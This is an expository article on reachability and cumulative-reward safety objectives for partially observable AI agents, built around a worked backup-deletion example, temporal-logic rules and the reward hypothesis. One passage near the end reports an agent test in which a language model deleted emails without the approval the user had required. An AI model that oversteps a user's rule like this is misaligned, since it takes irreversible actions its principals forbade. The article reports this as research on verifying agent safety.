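# Reachability and cumulative reward as safety objectives for AI agents that cannot see the whole state

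## Hidden states, beliefs and two kinds of objective

An AI agent that acts in many steps, such as a robot crossing a warehouse or a program cleaning up a file server, can do harm at any step. Anyone training or verifying such an agent for safety must define "safe" in a form that a computer can evaluate. Two forms are widely used. A *reachability objective* concerns the probability that a run of the agent ever enters a particular set of states. For safety, these are bad states, such as those in which a customer's data no longer exist, and the designer wants the probability to be small. A *cumulative reward objective* assigns a number to each step, positive for useful work and negative for harm, and the designer wants the sum over the run to be large. Reachability comes mainly from formal verification, the part of computer science that proves properties of hardware and programs. Cumulative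 reward comes from operations research, and most reinforcement learning agents, which improve by trial and error, also maximise it.

Both forms are fairly easy to work with when the agent always knows the state of the world, but often it does not. For example, a program about to delete files cannot observe every fault in the backup; at best it can run a check that is sometimes wrong. The standard mathematical model for this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

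### The model

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set out the version that most AI researchers use. It has finite sets of states, actions and observations. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. An observation function O(o | s′, a) gives the probability that the agent then receives observation o, and a reward function R(s, a) gives the expected reward for the step. The model also needs a probability distribution over the starting state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

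Some researchers attach exactly one observation to each state instead of a probability distribution over observations. This loses no generality, because the state can include the noisy reading, as in "backup intact, last reading bad". Verification researchers also add *labels*, which are named facts, such as "data lost", that are true or false in each state. The designer can then write the objective in terms of labels instead of listing individual states.

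A *path* is the sequence of states and actions in one run: s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. A *history* consists of the agent's actions and observations up to some moment. A *policy* (also "strategy" or "scheduler") is a rule that chooses an action, or a probability distribution over actions, based on the history. If two paths produce the same history, the policy has to make the same choice for both, even if their states differ.

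This restriction can greatly worsen the best achievable result, but in some problems it makes little difference. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of Orchard, a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. Storm is a probabilistic model checker, a program that computes the probabilities of events in models like these. In one variant of the game, somebody steals a random amount of fruit before the start, and the players cannot see how much is left. Their best probability of winning is 0.660, compared with 0.666 if they could see the trees.

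### Deleting data behind a doubtful backup

For example, a software agent might be asked to delete an old data set whose backup is corrupt with probability 0.1. Deleting the data finishes the job if the backup is intact, but loses the data permanently if it is corrupt. The agent can run up to two checks on the backup before deleting. Each check returns "good" or "bad" and is right with probability 0.8, whether the backup is intact or corrupt, and errors are independent across checks. After a bad reading, the agent must stop and leave the data alone.

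This gives a POMDP with five states: backup intact, backup corrupt, finished, data lost and stopped. A run that enters any of the last three stays there. The agent sees only the readings. If it could see the condition of the backup, it would delete only when the backup was intact, so it would finish with probability 0.9 and never lose data.

What it can do is keep a *belief*, a probability distribution over the states given the history. Write b(s) for the probability that the belief b gives to state s. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

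b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | b, a)

The sum carries the old belief forward through the transition. The factor O weights each state by how well it accounts for the observation, and the denominator, which is the total probability of seeing o, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A check does not alter the backup, so in the example the sum just returns the old belief. After one good reading:

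b′(corrupt) = (0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.02 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 2.7%

A second good reading multiplies the two terms by 0.2 and 0.8 again, which gives 0.004 ÷ 0.58, or about 0.7%. The calculation is quicker in odds, because a good reading is four times as likely from an intact backup as from a corrupt one, so each good reading divides the odds of corruption by four. The odds start at 1 to 9, then fall to 1 to 36 after the first good reading and 1 to 144 after the second.

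A bad reading instead multiplies the odds of corruption by four, to 4 to 9, which gives a belief in corruption of about 31%. The most likely state is therefore "intact" before any check, after a good reading and after a bad one, so an agent that acted only on the most likely state would always delete. Kaelbling and colleagues consider this shortcut and reject it. The agent needs the full distribution, which is sufficient because, given the current belief, the rest of the history adds no information about the current state. A policy can therefore take the belief as its input in place of the history, but only if the agent computes the belief from correct transition and observation probabilities.

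The agent has four plans to choose from. The probability of a finite stretch of path is the product of the probabilities of its starting state, the policy's choices, the transitions and the readings. *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models* (Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) gives the general construction for visible states, in which these products also determine a unique probability measure on infinite paths. For "delete after one good reading", the path to "finished" requires an intact backup and a correct reading, which has probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The path to "data lost" requires a corrupt backup and a wrong reading, which has probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. With two checks, both readings must be good, so the probabilities are 0.9 × 0.8² = 0.576 for "finished" and 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004 for "data lost".

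| Plan | Finishes | Loses data | Stops | Belief in corruption when deleting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 1 | none (never deletes) |
| Delete at once | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
| Delete after one good reading | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 2.7% |
| Delete after two good readings | 0.576 | 0.004 | 0.42 | 0.7% |

The third and last columns measure different risks. Under the one-check plan, the agent loses data in 2% of all runs, but when it deletes, it believes the risk is 2.7%. The figures differ because the agent never deletes in 26% of runs, and 0.74 × 2.7% is about 2%. A designer therefore has to specify whether a risk limit applies to a whole run or to each action.

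The second check also gives up more chance of finishing for each point of loss it prevents. The first check lowers the chance of loss by 8 percentage points and the chance of finishing by 18. The second lowers the chance of loss by another 1.6 points and the chance of finishing by another 14.4. Whether the second check is worthwhile depends on how bad a loss is, which the model does not yet specify.

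### Policies with limited memory

A policy that depends on the whole history may need more and more memory as the run goes on. A *finite-state controller* is a policy that uses a fixed amount of memory. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) describes one by a set of memory states, a rule for choosing the next memory state from the current one and the latest observation, a rule for choosing an action from the memory state, and a choice of starting memory state. "Delete after two good readings" needs four memory states: no reading yet (check), one good reading (check again), two good readings (delete), and a bad reading (stop). The controller does no Bayesian arithmetic while it runs because the designer has done it beforehand.

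The memory an agent needs can grow quickly as its sensors get worse. In the best-known POMDP example, from Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent faces two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, opening the other gives −100, and listening for the tiger gives −1. When listening is right 85% of the time, the best long-run policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. At 65%, the difference must be five, so the controller is larger. Nobody knows a general bound on the size of the best controller in terms of the size of the problem, and some problems have no best finite controller. *Solving POMDPs by Searching in Policy Space* (Hansen, 2013) shows that, for discounted reward, a finite controller can still come within any chosen margin of the optimum.

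### Objectives as sets of paths

A reachability objective sorts paths into two groups. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing POMDPs*, define it, for a set X of target states, as a set of paths:

Reach(X) = { paths with sₜ ∈ X for some t ≥ 0 }

One visit is enough, whenever it happens, and later events make no difference. The target can be something the designer wants or something the designer dreads. If it is a set B of bad states, the *avoidance objective* consists of all the other paths:

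Avoid(B) = { paths with sₜ ∉ B for all t ≥ 0 }

Verification papers call this a safety objective and usually define it by the permitted states. In *Playing Against Opponents With Limited Memory* (2020), for instance, Safe(T) is the set of plays that visit only states in T, so T is the complement of B. Every path belongs to exactly one of Reach(B) and Avoid(B), which *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) states as an identity between sets. The two probabilities therefore add up to 1 under any policy, so an agent that minimises the chance of reaching B also maximises the chance of avoiding it.

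Failures of avoidance and reachability look different in a log, though. A run that violates avoidance does so at a particular step, and nothing afterwards can repair it. A run that has not yet reached a goal may still do so later, so a finite log can't prove failure unless the goal has become impossible.

These definitions depend on the true state, not on what the agent knows. After deleting the data, the agent may never learn whether the backup was intact, but the path has still entered "finished" or "data lost". Asadi and colleagues also study a stricter objective, belief-reachability, in which the agent must at some point be certain that it is in a target state. If deletion produces no informative observation, every plan in the table has probability zero of achieving this for "finished", because the agent's belief that the backup is corrupt never falls to exactly zero. For safety, the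 ordinary definition is generally the right one, because it counts data as lost even if nobody has noticed the loss.

Pure avoidance has an obvious weakness, which is visible in the first row of the table. Stopping at once satisfies it perfectly: the probability of data loss is zero, and no other plan matches that. The same goes for any agent that has a harmless way of doing nothing. A designer who asks only for avoidance may get a useless agent, so designers usually add a goal. The *reach-avoid objective* does this within a single set of paths. Tkachev, Mereacre and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes*, describe it as reaching a goal set without leaving the safe set beforehand. With goal states G and bad states B:

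ReachAvoid(G, B) = { paths with sₜ ∈ G for some t, and sₖ ∉ B for all k ≤ t }

When the goal is added in this way, a run that ends in "stopped" fails the objective just as one that ends in "data lost" does, so the agent has no reason to prefer stopping to losing the data. In the backup example, a run can finish or lose the data but not both, so the probability of meeting the reach-avoid objective is the "finishes" column. The plan with the highest probability is to delete at once, which is also the plan that loses data most often. To get a more careful plan, the designer has to set a separate limit on the probability of data loss or assign different rewards to the outcomes.

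### Rewards as functions of paths

A reward objective gives each path a number instead of sorting it into one of two groups. The reward at step t is written rₜ. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) covers four common ways of combining a path's rewards into one number.

| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| Total reward over N steps | r₀ + r₁ + … + r₍N−1₎ |
| Total reward | r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … |
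| Discounted reward | r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with 0 < γ < 1 |
| Limit-average reward | the average of the first n rewards, as n grows without bound |

The total reward over an infinite run may not exist. If the rewards alternate between 1 and −1, the running total goes 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. Latha and colleagues avoid this by allowing only non-negative rewards for the infinite total. Baier and colleagues allow both signs and take the lower limit of the running totals, which here is 0. This matters for safety because penalties are negative rewards and credit for useful work is a positive one. The problem doesn't arise in the backup example, because every run ends after at most three actions.

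Discounting makes the sum finite whenever the rewards are bounded. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the discounted sum also equals the expected total reward if the run ends after each step with probability 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, a reward or penalty 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. A designer who picks a discount factor for mathematical convenience is therefore also deciding how much a late accident matters.

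Limit-average reward is suited to agents that run indefinitely. Any finite stretch of the path drops out of it. An agent that destroys a data set on its first day and then does flawless work forever has the same limit average as one that never destroyed anything, however large the single penalty was. (The average itself can fail to settle down, and researchers then take its lower or upper limit.)

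Under any policy the path is random, so its cumulative reward is random too, and most work uses the expected value. This is practical because a plan's expected value splits into the reward now and the expected reward later, which lets an algorithm work backwards from the end of the run. But two policies with the same expected reward can carry very different risks, so Latha and colleagues also cover measures of the spread or the bad tail of the distribution. Conditional value-at-risk, for example, is roughly the average over the worst few per cent of runs. To fully specify a cumulative reward objective, the designer must therefore choose the rewards, how to add them up and which statistic to use.

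### Maximising and meeting a threshold

For either kind of objective, the designer can look for the best achievable value or set a threshold and check whether the agent meets it. Classical probabilistic model checking checked thresholds and returned yes or no. Current tools also compute the value itself. For the full Orchard game, Volk and colleagues find that the maximal probability of winning, a reachability objective, is 0.631. The expected number of rounds, a cumulative reward that grows by 1 each round, lies between 20.9 and 22.3, depending on the players' choices.

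When states are hidden, policies can sometimes get arbitrarily close to a probability of success that none of them reaches. Suppose the agent could check the backup as often as it liked, without having to stop after a bad reading, and that success meant eventually deleting if the backup is intact or stopping if it is corrupt. With enough checks, the agent could bring its probability of success arbitrarily close to 1. No policy would reach 1, because any finite series of readings can come from either kind of backup, and an agent that keeps checking forever never decides. The value of an objective is the supremum of its probability over all policies, which is the smallest number that no policy exceeds. Asadi and colleagues distinguish *almost-sure* success, where some policy succeeds with probability exactly 1, from *limit-sure* success, where policies can get arbitrarily close to 1. The modified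 backup problem is limit-sure but not almost-sure.

Thresholds need equally careful wording. The one-check plan loses the data in exactly 2% of runs, so it meets a limit of "at most 2%" but not a limit of "below 2%". It also matters whether the limit has to hold for some policy or for every policy. Three of the four plans keep the loss at or below 2%, so some policy meets that limit. Not every policy does, because deleting at once loses the data in 10% of runs. The claim about every policy is the one to check if nobody knows which policy the agent will follow.

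A threshold does not rank the plans that meet it. Under "at most 2%", stopping, checking once and checking twice are equally acceptable, although the chance of finishing the job ranges from zero to 72%. Minimising the probability of loss permits only the agent that does nothing.

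## The case for bounding the probability of a bad event

A limit such as "lose the data in at most 2% of runs" does not rank the plans that meet it, but it separates acceptable plans from the rest, which is the purpose of a specification in formal verification. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker like Storm, accepts this limit as the formula P≤0.02 [ F lost ], where F stands for "eventually". According to PRISM's *The P operator*, such a formula is true in a state if the probability that a path from that state has the bracketed property is within the bound.

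A 2% bound on the probability of a bad event means the same thing to an engineer, an insurer and a regulator, and once the agent has run a few thousand times they can compare it with how often the event occurred. A penalty of −100 has meaning only relative to the other rewards, because multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) argues for stating goals in a formal language partly to avoid "manual, error-prone reward engineering". Somebody still has to choose the 2%, though, and the theory doesn't help with that choice.

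Limiting the probability of a bad event also prevents an agent from making up for harm with useful work. In a sum of rewards, enough useful work outweighs any finite penalty, but it has no effect on whether the agent meets a probability limit. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates safety constraints from ordinary task requirements because an agent that does a task badly can often try again or make up for it elsewhere, whereas breaking a safety constraint may do damage that no later success repairs.

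### Checking a policy and showing a violation

To check a limit on the probability of a bad event, a verifier needs only the policy and the model of the environment. If the policy is a finite-state controller, it and the model form a finite Markov chain whose states are pairs of a world state and a memory state. The probability of reaching "data lost" in that chain doesn't depend on whether a person or a learning algorithm produced the controller.

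The model checker may itself be wrong. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) lists programming bugs, unsound algorithms, rounding errors and faults in outside solvers as possible causes. It proposes that the model checker produce a certificate that a much simpler program can check. To certify an upper bound on the probability of reaching a bad state, the model checker gives every state s a number x(s) between 0 and 1, with x = 1 in the bad states. The simple program then confirms that, in every other state and for every available action, x(s) is at least the expected value of x at the next state. If so, x(s) is at least the probability of ever reaching a bad state from s. This bound holds for reaching a bad state within zero steps, and if it holds within n steps, the checked condition extends it to n + 1.

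The certificate for "delete after one good reading" assigns 1 to "data lost" and to "corrupt, about to delete", 0.2 to "corrupt, about to check", and 0 to every state in which the backup is intact or the run has ended without loss. The 0.2 passes the check because a corrupt backup gives a good reading with probability 0.2, and otherwise the agent stops. Chatterjee and colleagues proved the method sound in the proof assistant Isabelle, generated a verified checker from the proof and added certificates to Storm. Their method also covers expected rewards, so independent checking supports formal models in general and only weakly favors probability limits over rewards.

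A better argument for bounding the probability of a bad event is that, when a policy breaks the limit, the verifier can usually list finite runs that end badly and whose probabilities add up to more than the limit. *High-level Counterexamples for Probabilistic Automata* (2013) describes such a set as the probabilistic counterpart of the single failing run that an ordinary model checker returns. One run is enough to show that "delete at once" breaks a 2% limit. In that run, which has a probability of 10%, the backup is corrupt, the agent deletes, and the data are lost. A list of bad runs can't refute a claim about average reward so directly, because good runs outside the list may make up for them.

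The list of failing runs can become too long to be useful. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) gives the example of a loop that fails with a small probability ε on each pass. Showing that failure is more likely than not takes about 0.69/ε runs, or 693 for ε = 0.001. These runs differ only in how many times they go round the loop. In some models, no finite list exists. Baier, Chau and colleagues (2025) instead compute small fragments of the model, each of which is enough to establish the result, in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes*. In the loop example, the fragment is the loop and its exit.

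### From a rule to a set of bad states

Many safety requirements concern the order of events, which a set of states cannot express directly. "Never delete before a check" is one. Verification researchers write such rules in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced for reasoning about programs in 1977. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic: X (in the next step), F (eventually), G (always) and U (until). The deletion rule needs a variant, the weak until W:

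(not delete) W check

With the weak until, the rule forbids deletion until a check has taken place, and forbids it permanently if no check ever happens. The ordinary until would also require the agent to check eventually, so an agent that stopped immediately would break the rule. Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025), in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, include the weak until in their language of safety formulas and exclude the ordinary one, because a finite run can show that an agent has broken a safety formula but never that the agent will continue to satisfy it.

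Temporal logic is now the dominant language for specifying agents built on large language models, according to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026). One of the survey's examples forbids access to data in any state where the agent is not authenticated. *MENTOR* (2026) is a shield that translates a written manual into LTL rules about the order of an agent's tool calls and blocks calls that would break them.

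To compute the probability that an agent breaks a rule, the verifier first turns the rule into a finite automaton, a device that reads the path step by step and keeps a small memory. For the deletion rule, three memory states are enough:

- "Unchecked" is the starting state. A check moves the automaton to "checked", and a deletion moves it to "broken".
- "Checked" is permanent, since the rule permits everything after a check.
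- "Broken" is permanent too.

The next step is the *product* of the environment and the automaton. Its states are pairs (s, q) of a world state and a memory state, and its transition probabilities are those of the environment, with the automaton following along:

T((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = T(s′ | s, a) if q′ is the automaton's next memory state, and 0 otherwise

Baier, Chau and colleagues let the automaton read only states. Recording the agent's latest action in the state gives their version. With five world states and three memory states, the backup example has 15 pairs, and a run can reach ten of them. The rule is now an avoidance objective, which requires that the run never enter a pair whose second part is "broken".

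Take an agent that follows the one-check plan in 95% of runs but in the other 5% skips the check and deletes at once. Its runs end in five different pairs:

| World state | Automaton | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | Checked | 0.684 |
| Data lost | Checked | 0.019 |
| Stopped | Checked | 0.247 |
| Finished | Broken | 0.045 |
| Data lost | Broken | 0.005 |

The agent breaks the rule in 5% of runs, and nine in ten of those runs end without harm. It loses data in 2.4% of runs, above the 2% limit, and most of those losses follow a check that wrongly came back good. If the agent always followed the rule, it would still lose data in 2% of runs. Reducing losses further would take a better check or a second one, and the rule requires neither.

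A result about the product is useful only if it also applies to the original environment. Each path of the environment corresponds to exactly one path of the product, with the same probability, because the automaton is deterministic. Policies also correspond. When the agent sees the state, a policy for the product may depend on both s and q, and an agent in the original environment can follow it by running the automaton in its own memory. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning Under Uncertainty* (2018) shows that a policy that needs no memory in the product needs one memory mode per automaton state in the original environment.

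For the product to match the original model when states are hidden, it must not give the agent new information. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (Zhou, Gao and Yu, 2026) therefore has the product emit only the original observations. A policy then has the same information in both models, so the best achievable probability of satisfying the rule is also the same. Under the deletion rule, the agent always knows q because it knows its own actions. Under the rule "never delete a data set whose backup is corrupt", it would not always know q, so its belief would have to cover pairs of state and q.

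### Rules about infinite runs

Some rules concern an entire infinite run. For example, no finite part of a run can show whether the agent has kept the rule "verify the backups again and again, forever" (G F verify). Such rules belong to the *ω-regular* class, which consists of all sets of infinite paths that a finite automaton can recognise and includes everything expressible in LTL.

When the agent sees the state, these rules also reduce to reachability. The verifier builds the product as before and looks for *end components*, which are parts of the product in which the agent can stay forever and move from any state to any other. *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) states that once the agent is inside an end component, some policy keeps it there and visits every state of the component infinitely often with probability 1. If the automaton accepts such runs, the end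 component is accepting, and an agent that enters it can satisfy the rule with probability 1. The highest probability of satisfying the rule is therefore the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component. A verifier that can compute reachability probabilities can handle the whole class, which is why verification tools put so much effort into computing them.

Baier, Chau and colleagues extend the reduction to several rules, each with its own probability limit. For example, a server might have to serve every request with probability above 0.9 and fail with probability below 0.01. Their method collapses each maximal end component into a single state and adds one exit for each combination of rules that the agent can satisfy by staying inside. The limits on the rules then become limits on the probability of reaching particular exits. The amount of computation grows exponentially with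 the number of rules, and the automaton for even a single LTL formula can be very large.

This shortcut fails when states are hidden. Zhou and colleagues give an example with two states in which the agent succeeds by alternating between actions a and c. In one state it has to take c, but in the other c leads to a trap. An agent that sees the state can alternate safely forever, but if it cannot tell the two states apart, no action is right in both. An analysis of the visible product still marks both as certain successes. The general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case. The deletion rule avoids this difficulty because "broken" is a set of product states and the translation never uses end components.

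### Rules about beliefs

The rules so far refer to what happens in the world, but a designer may also want to restrict what the agent does when it is unsure. *Control Synthesis in Partially Observable Environments for Complex Perception-Related Objectives* (2025) replaces the labels of LTL with linear inequalities over the belief, such as b(corrupt) ≤ 0.01. The agent must then reach or avoid regions of belief space, possibly in a set order. For example, it may have to locate an object to within a given certainty before approaching it.

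In the backup example, the rule "never delete while b(corrupt) is above 0.01" permits the two-check plan, which deletes at a belief of 0.7%, and forbids the one-check plan, which deletes at 2.7%. A 2% limit on data loss over the whole run permits both. The belief rule is one way to apply a risk limit to each action. The agent can check whether it satisfies the rule before acting, whereas it may never find out whether it has lost the data. But the rule protects against harm only as far as the belief is accurate. If the sensor is less reliable than the agent's model specifies, the agent can follow the rule and still lose data far more often than its beliefs imply.

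In belief rules, negating a statement of confidence does not give confidence in the opposite. *Planning with SiMBA* (2022) uses propositions of the form "the system is in this region with at least a given probability". After one good reading, the agent is neither 99% sure that the backup is intact nor 99% sure that it is corrupt. The paper therefore adds a separate proposition for being confident that the system is outside the region. An earlier logic, in *Technical Report* (2013), also allows rules about the overall uncertainty of a belief, measured by its entropy, so a designer can have the agent gather information before it commits itself.

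### What PRISM accepts

For POMDPs, PRISM supports a much smaller language than full LTL. PRISM's *Partially Observable Models* lists six forms, which are the minimum and maximum of three quantities: the probability of reaching a target, the probability of reaching it while remaining in a permitted set, and the expected reward accumulated before reaching it. A user can also replace the minimum or maximum with a threshold. These forms cover avoidance, reach-avoid and one kind of cumulative reward.

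The target and the permitted set must be observable, meaning that the observation alone shows whether the current state belongs to them. This is because *Verification and Control of Partially Observable Probabilistic Systems*, by Norman, Parker and Zou, turns the POMDP into a fully observed model whose states are beliefs, and counts a belief as having reached the target only if every state to which it assigns nonzero probability is in the target. An observable target ensures that each belief lies entirely inside or entirely outside it. Otherwise, if deletion gives no informative observation, the agent is never certain that it has lost the data, so the method would calculate a loss probability of zero for a plan that loses data in 2% of runs.

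A modeller can fix this by giving "data lost" its own observation. With a single target, the added observation gives the agent no advantage, even though a real agent would not receive it. Once the run has entered the target, later actions cannot change the outcome, so the observation comes too late to be useful. Before that, an agent without the observation can act as if it could receive one but hadn't yet. With two targets the argument fails, because an agent that learned it had lost one data set might treat the next one differently.

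### Harms of different sizes

An avoidance objective treats all bad states alike. If B contains both "one temporary file lost" and "all customer records lost", a 1% chance of the first counts as much as a 1% chance of the second. Once a run has lost one file, it already counts as a failure, so the objective gives the agent no reason to save the rest.

The usual reply is to set a separate limit for each bad event, such as at most 5% for losing a temporary file and at most 0.01% for losing customer records. Ohlmann and colleagues report that, when the agent sees the state, a verifier can decide in polynomial time whether one policy meets several avoidance limits together. The policy may have to randomise. Suppose the agent in the backup example may lose data in at most 1.5% of runs and must finish in at least 60%. The one-check plan loses data too often and the two-check plan finishes too rarely,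 but an agent that picks between them by a fair coin toss loses data in 1.2% of runs and finishes in 64.8%.

Ohlmann and colleagues go further and nest one probability limit inside another, so that a formula can require the agent to stay, with high probability, in states from which later harm is unlikely. They give an algorithm for some of these formulas, but it is still unknown whether any algorithm can handle all safety formulas of this type.

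Setting a separate probability limit for each set of harms distinguishes them by severity, but only coarsely. All the harms in one set count the same, and an agent that stays far below its limit for serious harm is not allowed a higher probability of minor harm in return. Some designers want this rigidity, while others see it as a reason to assign each harm a penalty instead.

### Hazards that never end

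If an agent has the same probability h of causing harm at every step, independently of the past, its probability of still being safe after n steps is (1 − h)ⁿ. For any h above zero, this tends to zero as n grows, so over an infinite run a careless agent and a very careful one both have zero probability of staying safe.

| Hazard per step | Safe after 1,000 steps | Safe after 1,000,000 steps | Safe forever | Expected steps to failure |
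|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 36.8% | about 3 × 10⁻⁴³⁵ | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 36.8% | 0 | 1,000,000 |

Shen and colleagues prove that an agent can be almost sure to cause harm eventually even if its hazard varies and the opportunities are not independent. It is enough that the hazard at the k-th opportunity, given no earlier harm, is at least εₖ, where the sum ε₁ + ε₂ + … is infinite. Harm can therefore be almost sure even if the hazard keeps shrinking. With hazards of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the probability that the agent is still safe after n opportunities is 1/(n + 1), which tends to zero. But with hazards of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the sum is finite and the agent stays safe forever with probability 1/2.

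Shen and colleagues connect this to tests of language model agents. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to ask for approval before deleting any email, talks about other things at length, and then asks it to continue cleaning the inbox. In 11.5% of cases across 103 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the earlier rule, even though it kept the rule when the user restated it. If 11.5% were a lower bound on the hazard at every opportunity, the probability of a violation over ten opportunities would be at least 71%. The experiment doesn't establish that lower bound, because it averages over different scenarios, and an agent might fail reliably in a few of them and never in the others.

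The objection also fails for agents whose runs can end safely. In the backup example, the one-check plan's probability of loss stays at 2% however long the wait. The objection applies to agents that keep working indefinitely and can never make the hazard negligible. *EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the normal situation in robotics, where the probability of staying safe forever is typically zero in every state and so cannot be used to tell which states are safer.

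One reply is to add a time bound, such as "no harm within 1,000 steps". In the table, this clearly separates the two agents, which score 36.8% and 99.9%. The verifier can add a step counter to the state and treat the bounded rule as ordinary reachability, which fits the product construction. The designer then has to justify the horizon. The bounded objective does not penalise harm at step 1,001, so an agent that optimises it has no reason to prevent that harm. If the horizon is too long, both scores approach zero again.

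Expected time to failure needs no horizon. For a finite Markov chain, let Q be the matrix of transition probabilities among the safe states, and let the row vector a give the starting probabilities of those states. *Matrix asymptotic calculus for plug-in maximum likelihood estimators in finite Markov chains* (2026) gives the standard formulas, in which **1** is a column of ones and I is the identity matrix:

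Pr(still safe after k steps) = a Qᵏ **1**

Expected steps to failure = a (I − Q)⁻¹ **1**

The second measure, the expected time to failure, is the sum of the first over all k. It is also a cumulative reward, with 1 for every step that starts in a safe state, so this reply relies on the other kind of objective. It works only if failure is eventually certain. In the backup example, all four plans have some chance of never losing data, so the expected time to loss is infinite for each. An average can also hide early failures. An agent that fails at once in half its runs and after two million steps in the other half has the same expected time to failure as the careful agent in the table. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) says that comparing defence policies by mean time to failure misses part of the long-term trade-off in costs.

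Jang and colleagues propose measuring safety by the rate at which it decays. Under a fixed policy, if the agent can get from any safe state to any other, the probability of still being safe after t steps is close to c · φ(s) · λᵗ for large t, where c is a constant, φ(s) measures how favourable s is as a starting state, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the policy but not on the starting state. The two agents in the table have λ = 0.999 and λ = 0.999999. Jang and colleagues also plot survival from three starting cells in a small grid world where the robot moves as intended 60% of the time. The three curves soon fall at the same rate, with survival from the safer cells staying higher by a constant factor.

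## The case for pricing every outcome

A reward function can set a separate penalty for each harm. If the penalty is 5 points for losing a temporary file and 100,000 for losing all customer records, the agent has reason to take far more care over the records, and after losing one file it still has a reason to save the others. The expected total also ranks every plan, including those that would be equally acceptable under a 2% limit on data loss.

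Many reinforcement learning researchers go further and hold that a sum of rewards can express any goal. This *reward hypothesis* comes from Richard Sutton, a founder of the field. As *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) quotes it, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be understood as maximising the expected sum of the rewards an agent receives, where each reward is a single number. The hypothesis is about what a reward can express, whereas Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton claim that pursuing reward is enough to drive an agent to perceive, plan and communicate, as summarised in McGill University's *Reward is Enough*, a lecture based on their paper. An agent could do all of these things while pursuing a badly chosen reward.

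In one sense the reward hypothesis is trivially true. If the goal is for the agent to follow a particular policy that picks an action for each state, the designer can give +1 for the policy's action and −1 for any other. Mehran Shakerinava and Siamak Ravanbakhsh make this point in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022). But a designer who already knew the right action in every state could program it directly. Choosing rewards is harder when the designer knows only which outcomes are better than others.

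### What preferences must be like

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which preferences a reward can represent. They start from someone who compares probability distributions over finite histories. In the backup example, the histories have to include the outcome as well as what the agent observes. (Bowling and colleagues also give a version of their result from the designer's viewpoint.) The preferences must satisfy five axioms:

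- *Completeness*: given any two distributions A and B, the designer prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: a designer who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
- *Independence*: a designer who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble between B and C, whatever C is.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
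- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting a step in front of a future changes its value in the same way whatever that future is.

All but the last come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that anyone with such preferences ranks distributions by the expected value of some utility function u. A utility function over whole histories can give any number to any history, so it need not be a sum of rewards.

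Temporal γ-indifference closes the gap. Write t·A for the distribution in which the transition t happens first and a history drawn from A follows. The axiom says that each t has a number γ(t) for which the designer is indifferent between two gambles. The first gives t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) and otherwise B, and the second gives t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) and otherwise A. Indifference means equal expected utility, so after multiplying by 1 + γ(t):

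u(t·A) + γ(t) u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t) u(A)

Rearranging puts everything about A on one side:

u(t·A) − γ(t) u(A) = u(t·B) − γ(t) u(B)

The difference is therefore the same for every future, so it depends only on t. Call it r(t), and set the utility of the empty history to zero. Then a history that starts with t and continues with h has utility r(t) + γ(t) u(h). Applying this step by step to a history of three transitions gives:

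u(t₁t₂t₃) = r(t₁) + γ(t₁) r(t₂) + γ(t₁) γ(t₂) r(t₃)

This is a cumulative reward, and it is *Markov*, meaning that each reward depends only on the current transition. The converse also holds, so Bowling and colleagues conclude that a Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy all five axioms. To get from finite histories to policies that run forever, they count one policy as better than another if the designer prefers its results at every sufficiently long horizon. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) explains that the preference may switch back and forth for a long time, as long as it eventually settles.

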